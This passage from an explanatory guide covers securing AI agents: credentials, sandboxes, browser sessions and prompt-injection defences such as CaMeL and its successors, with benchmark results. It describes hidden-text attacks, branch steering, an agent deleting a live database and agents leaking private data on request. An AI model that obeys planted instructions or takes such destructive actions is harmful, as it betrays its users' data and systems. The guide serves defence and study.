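| Separate accounts for test and live systems | Yes, if the agent could reach only credentials for the test account |
| Confirmation at the provider | Only if the agent couldn't give the confirmation itself |
| Delayed deletion | Yes, if somebody noticed and cancelled it in time |
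| Backups the agent can't reach | Mostly; changes since the last backup would be lost |

A token should allow only the actions that the task needs, and it should expire soon. How narrow a token can be depends on the provider, and even Railway's narrowest token would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. A short lifetime helps with forgotten tokens in old files but doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token it has just received. Codex's cloud service goes further and removes configured secrets after the setup phase, before the agent starts work.

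If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer rights than the employee who uses it and withdraw them without locking the employee out. Logs also show which actions the agent took. Similarly, Claude Cowork gives each session a limited token that can be cancelled separately from the user's. Anthropic leaves open whether agents should generally have their own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

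**Test and live systems should be in separate accounts**, because an agent can confuse two systems even when their names or volume numbers differ. If the agent then tries to delete a live volume with a test credential, the provider will refuse the request. The company must also keep live credentials off machines where agents do test work.

**Confirmation.** A website may ask the user to type a database's name before deleting it. This makes a person stop and think, but an agent can just type the name. Confirmation protects against an agent's mistakes when it has to come through something the agent can't use, such as an administrator's phone or a colleague's account.

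A provider can delay deletion by taking a database offline at once but keeping the data for a few days. Customers will probably notice the outage quickly, which leaves time to restore the database. The delay has to cover requests from programs, as Railway's now does, and the agent's credential must not let the agent skip it. Delayed deletion adds storage costs and is a problem for people who need their data erased immediately.

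A company can keep backups with a second provider, under credentials that the agent never receives. These work even if the company's other precautions fail and the provider has none of its own. They don't prevent the outage, but for a small company that can't change its provider's rules, they are the first protection to arrange.

### When the agent uses a logged-in browser

When a user logs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, called a session cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request to the site, which treats those requests as the user's until the session ends. That can take weeks.

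An agent that uses a browser where the user is logged in to a site usually gets all the user's rights on that site. If it opens the user's webmail to send a sales chart to a colleague, it can also read old messages, delete them or email anyone else. An API token could often restrict the agent to a few of these actions, but few websites offer a restricted browser session. A narrow token also wouldn't protect a cloud database if the agent could open the provider's website in a browser where an administrator was logged in.

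A sandbox for shell commands doesn't limit what an agent does by controlling the screen. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the user's actual desktop for this, and the user approves access one application at a time. Approving the browser can therefore expose every account that is open in it. A list of allowed websites reduces the number of exposed accounts, but the agent can still do whatever the user can do on those sites.

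One simple improvement is to give the agent a separate browser profile, logged in only to the accounts the task needs. A separate account with fewer rights is better where the site allows it. For instance, the agent's account could view a shared calendar but not change it. If the service has an API with suitable permissions, the agent may not need the browser at all. Users should also keep the second login step, such as a code on a phone, out of the agent's reach, so that a site can still require it before a payment or password change. Logging out afterwards normally ends the agent's access.

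### What the limits cost

Sandboxes can spare users many interruptions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. OpenAI's figures for Auto-review also show that most of Codex's actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Neither company's figures include how many tasks the agents completed, so the effect of sandboxes on task success is much less certain than their effect on prompts.

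Sandboxing makes some tasks harder, and Anthropic lists common tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs containers, is incompatible with it. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved server, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On a Mac, some cloud providers' command-line tools may fail when they check a server's identity. With the network off, an agent can't download a missing plotting package until somebody grants an exception.

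The usual fix is to run the troublesome tool outside the sandbox, but it then has the user's full access. A narrower exception, such as allowing one more folder or server, is safer where it works. Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside one, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside it.

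People may remove limits that often get in their way. In the UT Austin slides, the instructor lets Claude Code run any command without asking, except for about 20 forbidden patterns. The instructor justifies this by having copies of everything important elsewhere and reviewing the changes, but warns students not to start with the same settings. Many developers still seem to want firm limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were calls for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

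A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default. GitLab warns of the same problem in its own agent platform, where the only sign may be a line in the log. Both products have a setting that stops the work if the sandbox is missing. In GitHub's Copilot app, a command fails by default if the computer can't enforce the limits, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*.

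The UT Austin course has students test Codex's limits harmlessly by asking it to write a file outside the permitted folders, refusing the approval prompt, and checking that no file has appeared.

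## What if a web page or file tells the agent what to do?

Sandboxes and narrow credentials matter most when somebody is trying to make the agent act against its user. Suppose the page of exchange rates in the sales-chart example also contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI agent to email the sales file to a stranger. This is a prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the failure as a confusion between data and instructions, in which the agent obeys text it should only read.

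A model can mistake text on a web page for the user's instructions because the harness puts everything into one stream of text, including the user's request, the agent's earlier tool calls and the web page. The harness labels each part, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. A language model has only one channel for commands and data, whereas database software can avoid a similar problem by accepting them separately, so that a customer's name can't run as a command.

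A user may want the agent to follow some of the instructions it finds in files, such as the setup guide in a project's folder, so the agent can't ignore them all. It has to work out which ones the user meant it to follow, and an attacker will try to make planted instructions look like part of the job.

### What an attack needs

Planted text does serious harm only if the agent also has access to something valuable and a way to send or change it.

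| Ingredient | In the sales-chart example | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted material | The web page with the exchange rates | Take the rates from a file the user has checked |
| Something valuable | The sales file | Let a separate agent, with no access to the file, read the web |
| A way to send or change it | Email or an open network connection | Turn off the network and email once the rates have arrived |

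Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a narrower version of this combination, in which the third element is a way to send data out. But an agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without sending out any secrets.

Some jobs combine all three ingredients. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, can access years of private correspondence, and can send mail. Removing any one of these would make it much less useful, so developers also try to stop the attack itself. They can train the model to resist it, screen what the agent reads, check what it does, or decide how data may move before the agent reads anything untrusted.

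### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trains its models, including GPT-6 Astra, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In one test, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of planted instructions resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share that got through fell by a factor of about 18.

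The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks collected by the security startup Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The internal test used the same family of automated attackers as the training, which may partly explain the difference. The internal test also counted single attacks, while Gray Swan's allowed repeated attempts.

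Anthropic's models have improved too. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the company's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, shown here next to OpenAI's.

| Model | Who published the result | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
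| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, so the companies must have used different attacks or settings. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

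The number of attempts matters because an attacker can plant many versions of a text with little effort. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, for an older model and benchmark, 4.7% of attacks worked on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

Planted instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave browsing agents access to a simulated message board full of requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these requests in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

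### Screening what the agent reads

A harness can inspect a web page or file before the model receives it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A separate model can delete anything that looks like an instruction, or the harness can mark or encode untrusted text to make its origin more obvious, or repeat the user's request after the text. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, but they can't guarantee protection because they still depend on a model to recognise or resist the attack.

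In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector scans tool results for attempts to redirect the agent. If it finds one, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat the material with suspicion and stick to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does little harm, since the agent still receives the page, but the agent also receives the text of any real attack.

Meta combines a screening model with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour. According to VentureBeat, the pair cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) settings, and 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a malicious link to a colleague.

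### Checking what the agent does

A permission classifier can block a harmful action even if the screening fails. Because Claude Code's classifier never receives tool results, the planted text can't influence it directly. An attacker has to get past the detector, persuade the agent, and make the resulting action look like something the user wanted. Anthropic considers this much harder than defeating either layer alone.

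The second layer still misses some attacks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among attacks that Apollo hadn't shared with Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the shared examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

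Attacks that imitate routine work are especially hard to catch. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions ask the agent to run a preparation step before the tests. If that step runs a malicious program, he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent the damage. The user asked for the tests, and the command looks like part of running them.

### The Trajectory Labs test

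In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs measured how well training, screening and action checks work together. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all containing text planted to make an agent leak data, commit financial fraud or help steal passwords.

| Agent | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
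| Claude models in Claude Code | Checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The result is better evidence of the Claude models' resistance to attack than of auto mode's effectiveness. With the checks off, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review had more to prevent, and it stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, if the two sets of runs are comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review was still easier to attack than the Claude models without any checks.

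Anthropic commissioned the test, but Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with the company. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This could have made Claude's results worse, if Claude models share weaknesses, or better, if Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models in the table, which a determined attacker would do.

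Trajectory Labs also gave both products the same browser connection, so the test left out the protections built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. The figures for Codex are out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and GPT-6 Astra came out the following month.

All 720 attempts failed, but they cover only 72 scenarios, so there may also be undiscovered weaknesses. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would not rule out a serious weakness in up to about 4% of scenarios. Within weeks, in late August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

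### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

Training, screening and action checks all depend on a model judging correctly. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead limits what planted text can do even if it fools a model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent into a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted material.

Suppose the user wants the sales chart sent to a colleague, Bob, whose address is somewhere in the team's chat. CaMeL's planning model might write this program (simplified here):

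```python
sales = read_file("sales.csv")
page  = fetch_page(bank_url)
rates = reader("Extract the ten monthly rates", page)
chart = draw_chart(sales, rates)
chat  = read_channel("sales-team")
email = reader("Find Bob's address", chat)
send_email(to=email, attachment=chart)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts work together:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole program. It never receives the web page or the chat.
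2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, called `reader` here, extracts the rates and the address from the untrusted text. It has no tools, so it can only return values.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security rules.

The hidden instruction to email the sales file can't add a step to this program, because the model that writes the steps never receives it. Under this guarantee, which researchers call control-flow integrity, only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

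This doesn't guarantee that the values are right. A hostile page could supply false exchange rates, and a planted chat message could give a stranger's address as Bob's. The labels are meant to help with the wrong address. If the reader returned the stranger's address, a rule that sales figures may go only to approved colleagues would block the email, but no such rule would catch a false exchange rate that looked plausible.

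CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted, so it would not have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted in a stranger's prompt containing an instruction to send out cloud credentials. It does not prevent ordinary mistakes either, so a program that saves `chart.png` over last quarter's chart will still run.

#### The cost in completed tasks

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a harder test, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a lead agent delegates to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

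Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before the tools returned any results. If a plotting package is missing, an ordinary agent can look for another way to draw the chart, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that possibility. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the lead agent's program continued as if it had received the data it requested.

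The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to every tool description, which takes some work but only once per tool.

### CaMeL's successors

#### Several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate to one another, even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their example, one agent reads job applications from a database, a lead agent has them summarised, and a third agent sends the summary to a named person on Slack. The lead agent includes the summary in its message to the third agent, whose planning model treats the whole message as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database can add a new step, such as emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

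Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
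| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 percentage points on average, and less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, but other tests have found attacks that work on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that its score may reflect the particular attacks used rather than immunity to stronger ones. Attacks on Flash Lite may often have failed because the model was too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, as it completed only about 28% of the ordinary tasks.

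#### Agents that control a screen

Planning everything in advance is hardest when an agent works with a mouse and keyboard, because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the best version kept only 57% of a leading model's normal performance.

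An attacker can also exploit the program's branches. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, because the click was in the plan, but the agent still opens the malicious site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

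COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the requests that the agent's clicks send to websites. With an approved map of a site, it can allow one operation and refuse another, which a list of allowed addresses can't do. It can't check the meaning of free text in a permitted message, and it doesn't cover programs that communicate in other ways.

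#### Checking the whole program first

CaMeL checks its security rules at each tool call, so it may discover a violation only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of everything that could happen and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it shows the path to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

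CaMeL's checks depend on correct labels, and its labelling has a known gap. For example, a program might change a setting only if an untrusted message contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the setting stays the same and keeps its "trusted" label, even though its value now reveals that the message lacks the word. *The LLMbda Calculus* offers a mathematical framework for finding and closing such leaks.

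### Will better models be enough?

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own protections in place. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". If the trend continues, users could let agents read anything without the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL causes.

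OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view after a public competition with 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. They suggest this reflects a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Willison still prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

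Much of the disagreement is about how small a failure rate has to be. One failure in 500 may be tolerable for accidents, but an attacker can aim the same text at many agents. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If a planted text with that chance of success reached 100,000 agents, about 200 would follow its instructions. If an agent can move money or read medical records, a design that rules out the action the attacker wants is worth using even if it leaves some tasks unfinished.

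Better models still matter, because no design covers everything. A CaMeL agent still needs a model that can tell a real cookie notice from a fake one. CaMeL also causes fewer task failures with stronger models, probably because they better anticipate what could go wrong, so strict designs become more practical as models improve.

For the sales chart, a strict design has almost no drawbacks. A subagent without access to the sales file can fetch the rates, and the harness can pass on only ten numbers within a plausible range. The hidden sentence then never reaches the agent that has the sales file, and a hostile page can at worst make the chart slightly wrong.
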